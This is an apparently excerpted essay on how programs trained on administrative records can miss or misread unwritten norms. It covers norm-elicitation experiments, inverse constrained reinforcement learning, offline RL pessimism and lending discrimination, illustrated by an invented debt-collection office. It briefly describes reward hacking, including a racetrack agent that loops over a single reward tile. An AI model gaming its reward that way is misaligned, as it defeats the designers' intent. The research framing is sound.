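The sociologist Harold Garfinkel exposed such rules by having people break them. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he describes asking students to act like lodgers in their own homes for fifteen minutes to an hour, being polite and formal and speaking only when spoken to. In about four-fifths of the 49 cases, relatives were bewildered or angry and demanded an explanation, even though no household had needed a rule against being too polite.

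In another exercise, Garfinkel had students haggle over goods with fixed prices. A fifth of those who had to try only once backed out or gave up, but many of those assigned six attempts were surprised to find that haggling had a realistic chance of success, and planned to keep doing it. Haggling in shops and acting like a lodger at home were both rare before the exercises, yet shops sometimes went along with the haggling, while families objected strongly to the lodger-like behaviour. People can therefore avoid an action because of a norm that is weaker than they think. The office could learn whether this is true of its notices only by exposing real debtors to them.

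### Comparisons people refuse to make

Some actions are missing because people think it wrong even to consider them. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "taboo trade-offs", which involve exchanging money for something that a community treats as beyond price. In their first experiment, students from political groups ranging from libertarian to Marxist judged ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and taboo ones, such as votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for ordinary purchases and 4.48 for taboo ones. Libertarians showed little outrage at either, so even a strong taboo may not be shared by everyone in a society.

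In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital manager. In one version, the manager could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Tetlock and colleagues varied what the manager decided and how long the manager thought about it. The table shows participants' average outrage at the manager.

| | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
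|---|---|---|
| Saved the boy | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent the money on other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |

Thinking for a long time made the manager look worse, even when he saved the boy. In another version, he had one liver for two dying children, and thinking for a long time made him look better, with average outrage of 3.18 instead of 4.37.

Clerks who expect such reactions have a reason not to record that they considered and rejected a taboo option. An analyst who searches the files for rejected options will find the ones that were safe to discuss. Some people would also object to assigning any number to the harm of telling the neighbours, even if the calculation led the program not to tell them.

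Another experiment shows that a recorded action may also be unacceptable. Participants set the price of fire insurance for a homeowner in a high-risk area. Some then learned that 70 percent of the area's residents were Black, and could change their price. Among the participants with the most liberal views on race, 27 of 52 lowered their price, compared with 2 of the 48 most conservative. Without that information, the original prices would have stayed in the record as ordinary decisions.

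These decisions were imagined, and Tetlock and colleagues caution that people's real choices may not match the values they profess. Tetlock (2003) also writes in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody describes it as routine or as a tragic necessity. So a clerk who would never "tell the neighbours" might approve a "third-party notification" that a program ranked first.

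### Repugnance varies with time, place and detail

Roth calls a transaction repugnant when some people want to take part in it and others think nobody should. In his experience designing markets, this distaste limits what is feasible as much as technology does. It is hard to predict, because people judge transactions that seem similar very differently. The law punishes a supplier who pays a kickback to a company's purchasing agent, but few companies object when an airline gives frequent flyer miles to employees who book their own business trips.

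A program that extrapolated norms from similar recorded actions, as a fitted model does with money, could easily treat kickbacks as acceptable because they resemble frequent flyer miles.

Norms also change. In colonial America and the early United States, courts could imprison insolvent debtors or sentence them to indentured servitude. Records from that time would contain these actions, so a conservative method could treat them as well covered by the data. Lending at interest was once widely considered repugnant and is now ordinary in most places. An analyst who adds older files to get more data may therefore train the policy on norms that have since changed.

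Even a known ban is weak evidence of what people find unacceptable. Roth and Wang surveyed 2,225 people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States about surrogacy, prostitution and kidney exchange between rich and poor countries. Majorities in all four countries thought surrogacy and the kidney exchange should be legal, although Germany and Spain ban both. Support was somewhat higher where the law allowed a transaction, so law and opinion are somewhat related. But a German clinic's files contain no surrogacy agreements because of the law, even though most of the Germans surveyed would not have objected to them.

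### Asking about norms directly

Experimental economists have developed ways to measure norms without waiting for someone to break them. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) review the main ones in *Experimental methods*. In the two-step method that Bicchieri and Xiao introduced, people first give their own opinion on whether somebody should take an action. They then guess how many others said yes, and earn money if they are right. The guess shows what they believe their group thinks.

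Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber use a coordination game instead. Participants rate each possible action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate" and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. This gives them a reason to report the group's standard rather than their own view.

The office could run this game with its clerks in an afternoon. If nearly all of them rated telling the neighbours very inappropriate and moving the payment date very appropriate, the analyst would have evidence that more files could not provide.

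Somebody has to think of the actions to ask about, which is difficult when an action is missing because nobody thought of it. Krupka and Weber deliberately left out a neutral rating, so a clerk with no view still has to pick a side. The two-step method can also produce an apparent norm where people regard every option as neutral. The results depend on whom the office asks, since clerks paid to match other clerks will reveal clerks' standards, which may differ from those of debtors.

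### What a form has room for

An action can appear as a row only if the office has some way to record it. Suppose the invented office's software offers a menu with "letter", "phone call", "wage deduction" and "no action". A clerk who visits a debtor at home has to choose the nearest entry or describe the visit in a free-text note. If the analyst builds the list of actions from the menu, it will look as if no clerk ever made a home visit.

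The menu of actions can also hide a violation. If a clerk phones a debtor's neighbour, the software may record this only as a "phone call". If the debtor hurries to pay the next day, that payment will raise the estimated value of phone calls. The program would then make more ordinary calls because of money that came from breaking the norm.

Official statistics have similar gaps. According to *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, an article about Roth's recent book from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, murder for hire is so rare that FBI crime statistics don't account for it. Someone with only those statistics could not tell whether such murders never happened or happened but weren't counted separately.

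Free-text notes can fill some of these gaps, but they take work to use. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) worked with a charity whose staff visit homeless people and help them apply for housing. The charity's data fields cover housing placements and attempted contacts. But much of the benefit comes earlier, when a worker helps somebody collect documents, get medical care or keep an appointment. These steps appear mainly in the notes that workers write after every attempted visit, and 775 clients had about 40,000 notes over two years.

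Chae and colleagues worked with the charity to develop a scale of progress, from "no progress" to a new housing placement, and social work students used it to code a sample of notes. The students' coding implied that 4.6 percent of the notes from 2019 recorded a milestone. A language model without special training found milestones in only about 1 percent, and it overestimated the share of notes with "no progress" by 6.7 percentage points. Chae and colleagues think this is because the notes reflect the charity's own way of judging progress, which was not in the model's training data. Once the model was trained on the students' labels, it found the same share of milestones as they did.

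An analyst relying on the untrained model would therefore have undervalued the charity's work. With corrected labels, Chae and colleagues estimated that moving each client up one fifth in the ranking of contact frequency would raise the share whose housing improved from 22.5 to 27.9 percent (95 percent interval 23.0 to 32.8). This assumes no confounding, which they find plausible because outreach mostly follows a schedule. The estimate would be too high if workers visited more often when they sensed a client was close to getting housing.

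The scale measures progress, so it would not show what the workers refused to do. A worker's note about deciding not to contact a client's family, because the client was afraid of them, might well count as "no progress". Somebody would have to add a category for such decisions and pay experts to look for them, and the experts would still find only the refusals that workers had thought worth writing down.

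## Algorithms that infer prohibitions from what people avoided

Of the actions missing from a record, those that would have earned more reward are the most likely to have been prohibited. If clerks want to collect debts, and telling a debtor's employer and neighbours about the debt would collect more than anything they do now, something must be holding them back. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning builds on this idea. The analyst supplies a reward and a record of people who obeyed some unknown constraints, and the algorithm searches for the constraints that best explain why those people passed up reward. An action's absence alone doesn't show whether people thought it was forbidden or simply overlooked it, so the inference depends heavily on whether the reward can distinguish the two.

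### The method on a small case

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people pursue reward, but imperfectly. Let $\tau$ be a whole case, from the first decision to the last, and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. If the constraints allow the case, its probability is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\,k R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The number $k$ measures how strictly people pursue reward (at $k = 0$ they act at random). $Z$ is the sum of $e^{kR}$ over all allowed cases, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ruling out an action removes terms from $Z$, so every remaining case becomes more probable. The best constraint therefore removes as much expected behaviour as possible without removing anything in the record.

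In 100 cases where the invented office's clerks tried to collect the money, they sent 4 letters, made 18 phone calls and ordered 78 wage deductions. These actions brought in their usual averages of 20, 35 and 50. The analyst also lists three actions that the clerks never took. The straight-line estimate is that a notice to the employer and neighbours would bring in 65, moving the payment date to the day after payday would bring in 60, and an insulting letter would bring in 5. Clerks find the notice and the insulting letter equally unacceptable, but nobody has thought of moving the payment date. The table shows the shares that the formula predicts with $k = 0.1$.

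| Action | Brings in | Everything allowed | Notice ruled out | Notice and new date ruled out | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 20 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 4% |
| Phone call | 35 | 2.6% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 18% |
| Wage deduction | 50 | 11.8% | 25.0% | 77.9% | 78% |
| Notice to neighbours | 65 | 52.8% | – | – | 0% |
| New payment date | 60 | 32.0% | 67.9% | – | 0% |
| Insulting letter | 5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0% |

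The model predicts that clerks would send notices in more than half of all cases if everything were allowed. They sent none, so the algorithm rules out the notice first. It then recalculates the shares and rules out the new payment date. After each step, it checks how much the fit has improved using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the recorded ones. The two steps improve the fit by 0.75 and 1.14. Ruling out the insulting letter would improve it by only 0.009. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their tests, the algorithm stops without ruling out the letter.

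The algorithm correctly inferred one prohibition, wrongly inferred another and missed a third. It treated offering a new payment date as forbidden because doing so would have brought in money and nobody did it. It missed the prohibition on insulting letters because clerks who wanted money had no reason to send them. A hundred times as many cases in the same proportions would give the same result.

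Without the threshold, the best explanation would always be that everything outside the record is forbidden. Adding constraints one at a time keeps the calculation manageable. Scobee and Sastry prove that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75 percent of the probability that the best possible pair would remove, and that the figure never falls below 63 percent for larger sets.

### Grids, volunteers and robots

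In the main simulation, a traveller crosses a nine-by-nine grid by the shortest allowed route. From 100 journeys, the algorithm recovered bans on certain squares, one type of move and one kind of terrain. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move no traveller with that destination would want to make. With fewer than ten journeys and a very low threshold, many of the constraints it inferred were false, even though they fitted the journeys closely.

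Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had learned the walkers' reward from people who crossed the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three free ones. An office could copy this design if it had files from before a norm took hold, but an unwritten norm seldom has a starting date.

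Checking candidates one by one becomes impractical when situations and actions vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that gives each action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. A program learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraints, and then the network changes in the direction

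$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \log \zeta(\hat\tau_j)$$

where $\tau_i$ are the experts' cases, $\hat\tau_j$ are the program's, and $\zeta(\tau)$ multiplies the numbers for all the actions in a case. This makes the experts' actions look more acceptable and the program's less so. The two terms balance when the program behaves like the experts. An extra term discourages needless constraints.

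One experiment used a racetrack with tiles that give 3 points each time the program drives onto them. An ordinary learner drives back and forth over one tile instead of going round the track. With constraints inferred from drivers who went round, the program did the same. In two other experiments, simulated robots could move more easily backwards than forwards, but the expert never went further back than a certain line. The program learned not to cross the line and matched the expert's reward. A variant of GAIL, a well-known imitation method, also did both.

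The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues took the constraints each had learned from a four-legged robot and applied them to a simple point-shaped robot with a different task, and to the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only their own method's constraints let the new robots perform at expert level. Constraints from the GAIL variant and from a plain classifier also led to zero violations, but these robots earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraints. The two methods had apparently forbidden far too much, which a count of violations would not have revealed.

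Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that different constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well, so the original data don't identify the true ones. Researchers usually prefer the smallest set that explains the behaviour, but a society's norms may not be few or simple.

Liu and colleagues also show why it matters whether the algorithm learns a prohibition or a penalty. In the office example, a penalty of 16 lowers the value of a notice from 65 to 49, just below the deduction's 50. A flat ban on notices would explain the record equally well. But if notices came to bring in 80, their penalised value would be 64 and the program would start sending them, whereas under a ban it still would not.

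### When the reward is unknown

Most of these methods require the demonstrators' reward to be known in advance. The Liu survey arranges the field by how far each method relaxes this and other early assumptions, such as predictable outcomes, plentiful data and a single type of expert. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still takes the reward as known. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) allows for different types of expert by sorting them into groups with their own preferences while inferring the constraints they share. This would suit an office where some clerks care most about money and others about closing cases quickly.

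Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer constraints without using the rewards. They describe each demonstrator by average totals, such as calls and deductions per case, and count a policy as safe if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. Suppose one clerk averages four calls and no deductions, and another averages no calls and one deduction. A policy that averages two calls and half a deduction passes this test, but one that averages four calls and one deduction fails, even though clerks have used both actions. BCQ and similar methods, which judge one action at a time, could miss this difference.

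Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in this set satisfies the shared constraints if all the demonstrators did and the constraints limit weighted sums of the totals. They also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. Some norms don't fit this form, such as treating similar debtors alike. One clerk might follow that norm by always phoning, and another by always writing. A policy that chooses between phoning and writing at random for each debtor is in the safe set but treats similar debtors differently.

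This method produced safe policies in all 100 random trials on ten-by-ten grids, while methods that tried to express the constraints as part of a reward did not. In a simulated road junction, the researchers inferred constraints from cars turning left or right, then had a program drive straight on. It drove safely, and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. When the safe set was small, the search sometimes failed to find an acceptable way to drive, and the car waited in front of the junction.

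This caution makes the method poor at detecting norms. The safe set excludes both the notice and the new payment date, and without a reward the method has no basis for rating either as more likely to be prohibited.

### Learning constraints from records alone

The neural method of Anwar and colleagues needs a simulator, because the program has to try forbidden actions before the network can learn to forbid them. Offline versions need another source of examples of bad behaviour. One approach, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Guorui Quan and others, uses a fixed dataset of behaviour by both experts and less careful people. If some behaviour in the dataset would get more reward than the experts did, the method treats that behaviour as breaking a constraint. According to the survey, results were unstable and depended heavily on the settings and on the mix of good and bad cases.

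Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, worked with hospital records of sepsis and mechanical ventilation. Instead of collecting bad treatment decisions, they trained a model of how patients respond and used it to generate some. Their constraints also take account of a patient's history, because doctors often treat patients in the same current condition differently. The sepsis results show why a constraint seemed necessary:

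| Vasopressor decision (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | Doctors | Policy without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Change of more than 0.75 between two time points | 2.45% | 21.00% |

With the inferred constraints, the policy never made either kind of decision. This made it stricter than the doctors, and some of the patients they gave high doses may have needed them. Fang and colleagues themselves object to a simple cap on doses because patients tolerate different amounts.

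They also report that the constrained policy scored 8.85 percent higher than the unconstrained one on a measure based on survival. They calculate the score by choosing equal numbers of patients who lived and died, finding the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's, and counting the survivors in that half. A constraint against large doses moves the policy towards the treatment that healthier patients received, so the score could rise even if the constraint saved nobody. The comparison of deaths in the AI Clinician study has the same weakness.

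Driving data is more plentiful. The survey describes a benchmark built from recordings of cars on German highways, in which a program controls one car among the recorded traffic. The constraints to infer are a maximum speed of 40 metres per second and a minimum distance of 20 metres. Researchers can check the inferred limits against the ones they set, but nobody could check an inferred norm of debt collection this way.

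*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that needs only records of acceptable behaviour. It relies on the fact that somebody who stops while the reward is still rising has probably reached a limit. The office's clerks withheld at most 15 percent of wages, although larger deductions brought in more. From data like these, the method learns how the system responds near the recorded behaviour, generates slightly different behaviour that would earn more, and treats it as forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier offline methods and led to safer policies.

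The approach works for quantities such as a wage deduction, where 16 percent is close to 15. The notice to the neighbours isn't close to anything the clerks do, so a model of nearby behaviour is little help there. Even for deductions, the 15 percent limit could come from a norm, a law or the highest figure on an old form.

### How a mistaken reward misleads the algorithm

These methods need to know the reward for every action, including those that nobody took. This is easy on a grid, where anyone can measure the length of an unused path. In the office example, the figure of 65 for the notice is itself an extrapolation, so the methods start with the same error they might help to contain.

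Suppose the clerks have never taken a debtor to court, which would bring in 70 but cost 50 in fees. The table adds one missing action at a time to the letters, calls and deductions, using the same formula and threshold as before.

| Missing action | Reward the analyst uses | Predicted share | Improvement in fit if ruled out | Algorithm's conclusion | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court case | 70, fees left out | 85% | 1.92 | forbidden | too expensive |
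| Court case | 20, fees included | 4% | 0.04 | no constraint | too expensive |
| Notice to neighbours | 65 | 78% | 1.51 | forbidden | unacceptable |
| Notice to neighbours | 25 | 6% | 0.06 | no constraint | unacceptable |

Leaving out the fees makes the algorithm infer a prohibition that doesn't exist, and underestimating the notice makes it miss a real one. Missing the real prohibition does little damage while the estimate stays at 25, but if the estimate later rose to 80, no constraint would stop the program.

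The clerks' motives may also differ from the analyst's reward. In the 1,000 cases used earlier, 60 percent of their actions were letters and 10 percent were deductions. Even after ruling out every missing action, the formula predicts 4 percent letters and 79 percent deductions. Adding more prohibitions cannot correct these predictions, because all three actions are in the record. The remaining divergence of 1.59 suggests that the clerks were not simply maximising money.

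People may also avoid a profitable action for bad reasons. If loan officers refused creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood out of prejudice, the algorithm could infer that lending there was forbidden. A program that obeyed this constraint would continue the discrimination.

The analyst also needs to know what people could have done. Scobee and Sastry describe a car that never exceeds 100 kilometres per hour because of a speed limit, and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because of its engine. Their method treats both limits as constraints. This works for predicting how the car will move, but an office needs to know whether its software blocked an action or its staff rejected it.

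### Norms that people break at a price

A hard constraint allows no exceptions. Scobee and Sastry require every recorded case to comply, so a single notice in the files would remove notices from their list of candidate prohibitions. Many social norms do allow exceptions. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, give the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Similarly, a clerk might contact a neighbour after a sick debtor stops answering the phone. In both cases the norm still exists, but another consideration outweighs it.

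Glazier and colleagues represent such a norm as a penalty. They infer the reward that would explain people's behaviour, subtract the reward they already know, and interpret the difference as the price of breaking the norm. Suppose that, among clerks who go after the money, the record holds 785 deductions and one notice. The penalty $p$ then satisfies

$$e^{\,0.1\,(65 - p - 50)} = \frac{1}{785}$$

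which gives a penalty of about 82. With ten notices and 780 deductions, it would be about 59. The estimate therefore depends on clerks writing down their violations. It also turns the norm into a price, so the program would send notices once they brought in 82 more than a deduction, even if the clerks want them prohibited outright.

In tests on grids where moves sometimes failed at random, the method rarely inferred constraints that didn't exist. Across 50 new grids, a program that started with penalties the method had inferred on an earlier grid learned faster and earned more reward than one that started without them. Glazier and colleagues didn't count the constraints the method missed, because a forbidden square can't be detected from the data if no sensible route would cross it.

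Liu and colleagues describe another kind of soft constraint, a limit on the average cost of violations. An office might allow one notice per thousand cases because its clerks sent them at that rate. A program that maximises money would send those notices to the debtors who would pay most to avoid exposure, whereas the clerks may have sent theirs to debtors they were worried about.

### A list for people to review

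An inferred constraint is most useful as something to ask people who know the work about. In the small case, the algorithm narrowed the possible prohibitions to the notice and the new payment date. Clerks could rate both in the coordination game described earlier. They should also see the estimated reward behind each candidate, since they may know about court fees or other costs that the analyst left out.

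The list would still omit the insulting letter and any other unacceptable action whose estimated reward is low. But it is a sensible place to begin, because it puts first the missing actions that a program maximising the same reward would be most likely to choose. If the clerks approve the new payment date, the office can offer it to a few debtors and replace the estimate of 60 with a measurement.

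## Why staying close to past behaviour does not ensure acceptable behaviour

Experiments support a version of the idea that if an office's staff behaved acceptably, a program that stays close to what they did should too, even if its reward is only money. But they support it only under conditions that records of decisions about people often fail to meet. Where those conditions hold, an office that cannot list its norms might not have to, because conservative methods already keep a program near the record.

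### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward. They used standard offline methods to train policies on the altered data and scored those policies by the true reward. The table shows their results for ATAC, a pessimistic method, on the usual scale, where 100 is expert level.

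| Dataset | Average in the data | Plain imitation | True reward | All zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre attempts | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, attempts of varied quality | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, expert attempts | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert attempts | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

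On the mediocre Hopper data, the policy did slightly better when trained with wrong rewards than with the true one. The robot hopped well even when trained with the reversed reward, which penalises it for staying upright and moving forward.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". A pessimistic method gives low values to anything outside the record, so its policy tends to stay in recorded situations for as long as possible. The Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, and the longest ones are usually the best. A policy that stays within them for a long time has to keep hopping, whatever reward it was trained on.

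The half-cheetah is a simulated runner whose recordings are all the same length. On expert data, a policy that stays within the record still runs like an expert. On the mixed data, a policy can stay within the record by running well or badly, and ATAC did worse than the average attempt when trained with wrong rewards. The choice of method also matters. On mediocre attempts by a simulated walker, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but only 2.0 when every reward was zero.

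The theory behind these results treats pessimism as a hidden constraint. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the data, right or wrong, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for a combination outside the support and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

where $V^\pi_c$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the support. The learned policy is close to the best one if the record covers everything the best policy does, and if the policies that score highest on $\tilde r$ within this constraint also do well on the true reward. Li and colleagues call the second condition a positive data bias.

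*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) found similar robustness in a program that learns from patients' preferences. Its performance fell significantly only when all the training labels were wrong. The study suggests that pessimism kept the policy near the demonstrator's behaviour, which already served most of the goals patients might have.

### What the data had to look like

Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which Hopper and the walker fell. With those steps included, a policy could have fallen over and still stayed within the recorded data. For most methods, they also used the true score in the simulator to choose the strength of pessimism. The office has no such score for how acceptably its program treats debtors.

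Their safety result has a similar condition. If the record covers only safe situations, and at least one safe policy stays within it, a pessimistic learner will visit only safe situations with high probability. To test this, Li and colleagues took 16 simulated tasks with cost labels, deleted every step that had a cost and trained on the rest. ATAC stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on nine tasks, and PSPI, another pessimistic method, on six. The best specialised method for each task, which was trained on all the data and given the limit, stayed within it on seven. Deleting the bad steps worked about as well as using a specialised method, but neither approach was reliable.

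*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses wrong rewards to screen datasets. It treats a dataset as unsuitable for its purpose if a program does well on it with wrong rewards, because the scores then reveal little about how well the program learned the reward. The office could run the same test on its files by reversing the money reward. If the policy barely changed, the staff's past behaviour would be determining the result, whether that behaviour was good or bad.

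There is also a policy argument for learning offline. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose public documents that record how a learning system's designers chose its rewards, actions and data. They argue that offline learning carries less risk than full trial and error, and expect companies to start with it for that reason. A program that cannot explore is less likely to discover ways of earning reward that its designers didn't want, known as reward hacking. Outsiders can also examine a fixed dataset and policy more easily than a policy that keeps changing.

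This argument is sound as a comparison with online learning, but Gilbert and colleagues add that offline learning makes another risk more important, which is that the world can change and no longer match the data. They recommend monitoring continuously for this mismatch.

Li and colleagues' safety result would extend to norms if a single row of data were enough to determine whether an action is acceptable. The same action in the same recorded situation would have to be acceptable no matter how often the program takes it, what came before, or when it happens. In debt collection, whether an action is acceptable can depend on each of these.

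### When the record contains wrongs

US car loans show how ordinary-looking records can contain discrimination. In *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, Butler, Mayer and Weston (2023) linked credit records to borrowers' race and ethnicity. After controlling for creditworthiness, they found that approval rates were 1.5 percentage points lower for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants, and interest rates were 0.7 percentage points higher. Yet these borrowers defaulted less than comparable white borrowers, which points to bias rather than accurate judgement of risk.

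Much of the difference in rates can arise at the dealership. The lender quotes the dealer a minimum rate that the buyer doesn't see, and the dealer may add a markup. The economist Jonathan Lanning studied more than 7.5 million such loans from 2008 to 2013, according to *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023), a summary by the industry association AFSA. In an article for the Chicago Fed, Lanning reports that markups explained almost all of the gap in rates. Black borrowers disproportionately paid a markup of 2 percentage points, generally the highest allowed, which added nearly $1,400 in interest over a typical loan.

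A program that maximises profit might correct part of this discrimination. If lenders turned away minority borrowers who would have repaid, the program could detect the mistake from the outcomes of similar borrowers who were approved. But the markups brought in money, so maximising profit favours keeping them. Evidence from mortgages is consistent with this. An early draft of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) found that financial technology lenders did not discriminate in approvals. In the published version, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) estimate that Latinx and Black borrowers together pay over $450 million a year more than borrowers of equal risk. For one of the two main types of mortgage studied, the gap in rates was similar at technology lenders and other lenders.

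Suppose clerks in the debt office treated two districts differently, although debtors in both had similar debts and incomes. In both districts, letters, calls and deductions bring in their usual averages of 20, 35 and 50. The table gives the percentage of each.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 40 / 30 / 30 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| BCQ, threshold 0.1 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
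| BCQ, threshold 0.8 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the gap in deductions grows from 20 percentage points to 100, because deductions are common enough to pass in District A but not in District B. The gap disappears at 0.1, where everyone gets the harshest action, and at 0.8, where everyone gets the mildest. A strict limit on divergence from past frequencies would keep the gap near 20 points.

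The analyst cannot clean the data by deleting bad rows, because each deduction looks proper on its own and the discrimination lies in the difference between the two districts' rates. Removing the district column may not help if a postcode or an employer reveals the district. The analyst could reweight the rows to make the rates equal, but would need to know which groups to compare. *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, a 2021 working paper by Butler, Mayer and Weston, notes that car lenders keep no record of borrowers' race, so regulators had to infer it from names and addresses.

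Li and colleagues warn that offline learning is prone to existing social biases because it tends to stay within the recorded data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward doesn't easily remove these biases.

More recent data may contain less discrimination, but not necessarily none. After a federal regulator increased its scrutiny of car lenders in 2013, the extra interest paid by minority borrowers fell from 0.84 to 0.35 percentage points. The enforcement policy ended in 2018, so an analyst can't assume that loans from 2019 are fairer than loans from 2017.

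### When a rare action becomes routine

Some actions are acceptable only because they are rare. Suppose the office freezes a debtor's bank account in one case per thousand, and a hardship officer releases money for rent and food the same day. The officer has time for only one such case a week. If the program froze every account, most debtors would have to wait for that money, even though no individual freeze in the record would look wrong.

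A support limit places no cap on how often a program uses an action. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the ideal policy under such a limit as

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\;\pi_\beta(a \mid s) > \epsilon} Q(s,a)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0005$, freezing an account passes the test. If freezing also has the highest value, the policy does it every time, a thousand times as often as in the historical data. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.01 rules out freezes completely, even for a debtor who is moving money abroad to avoid paying.

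The practical version also lets a policy offset very rare actions with common ones. Enforcing the limit separately in every situation is impractical, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm sets a lower limit on the average logarithm of the past probabilities across situations. Suppose a fitted model gives the notice to the neighbours a probability of 0.0006, as in the earlier BCQ example. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a policy could send notices in up to 45 percent of cases and still meet the limit if it ordered wage deductions, with a past probability of 0.1, in the rest.

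Limits on divergence restrict rare actions more, but the effect depends on how the analyst measures distance. Under a Kullback–Leibler divergence limit of 0.1, deductions could rise from 10 percent of cases to about 26 percent, and account freezes could rise from 0.1 percent to about 3.7 percent. The increase in freezes looks like a small change in the overall mix of actions, but the hardship officer would have 37 times as many cases.

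Directly capping the rate of account freezes works better here. The office could allow at most twice the clerks' rate, or keep their exact rate, as SPIBB does for rare actions. Someone still has to decide which debtors' accounts to freeze, because a program that maximises the money collected may not pick the cases in which the clerks thought a freeze was justified.

Cleaning the data or using more recent data would not solve the problem. The freezes in the record were acceptable, so there are none to delete, and last year's freezes were as rare as those from ten years ago. They were acceptable because there were few at any one time, and no row in the data records that number.

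### When acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable sequence

Suppose clerks phone a fifth of their debtors each working day, and each call is short and polite. If the clerks chose at random each day, they would phone a given debtor on all five days of a working week about once in 3,125 weeks. In practice this would happen even less often, because a clerk who phoned a debtor yesterday usually waits before calling again.

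If the state contains only the size and age of the debt, the program has no information about yesterday's call. Phoning is a quarter as common as leaving the debtor alone, so it passes a BCQ threshold of 0.1 every day. If phoning has the highest estimated value, the debtor gets about twenty calls a month, which most people would consider harassment.

A Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.1 on each decision would allow about eight calls a month instead of the clerks' four, and several could still fall on consecutive days. A limit on the whole month would be more sensitive, because always phoning has a divergence from the clerks' behaviour of 1.6 on one day but 32 over twenty days. The method of Lindner and colleagues, which compares average totals per case with those of past demonstrators, could also rule out twenty calls.

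The most direct remedy is to add the number of recent calls to the state. The data would then contain few or no rows for a fifth call in a week, so a pessimistic method would avoid making one. The tendency that Li and colleagues describe would even help, because the policy would also avoid earlier calls that lead towards unrecorded situations.

This works only for combinations the analyst has thought of. Another department might be phoning the same debtor about unpaid rent, or the office might take 15 percent of someone's wages while also keeping their tax refund. Each step alone could leave the person enough to live on, but both together might not. Deleting rows cannot fix this when no single step is wrong, and more recent files will have the same problem if they have the same columns.

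### When an action was right for a reason outside the record

Hidden reasons can bias the estimated value of an action (see the section on evaluation). They can also make the same recorded action acceptable for one person and unacceptable for another, even if the program estimates the financial outcome perfectly.

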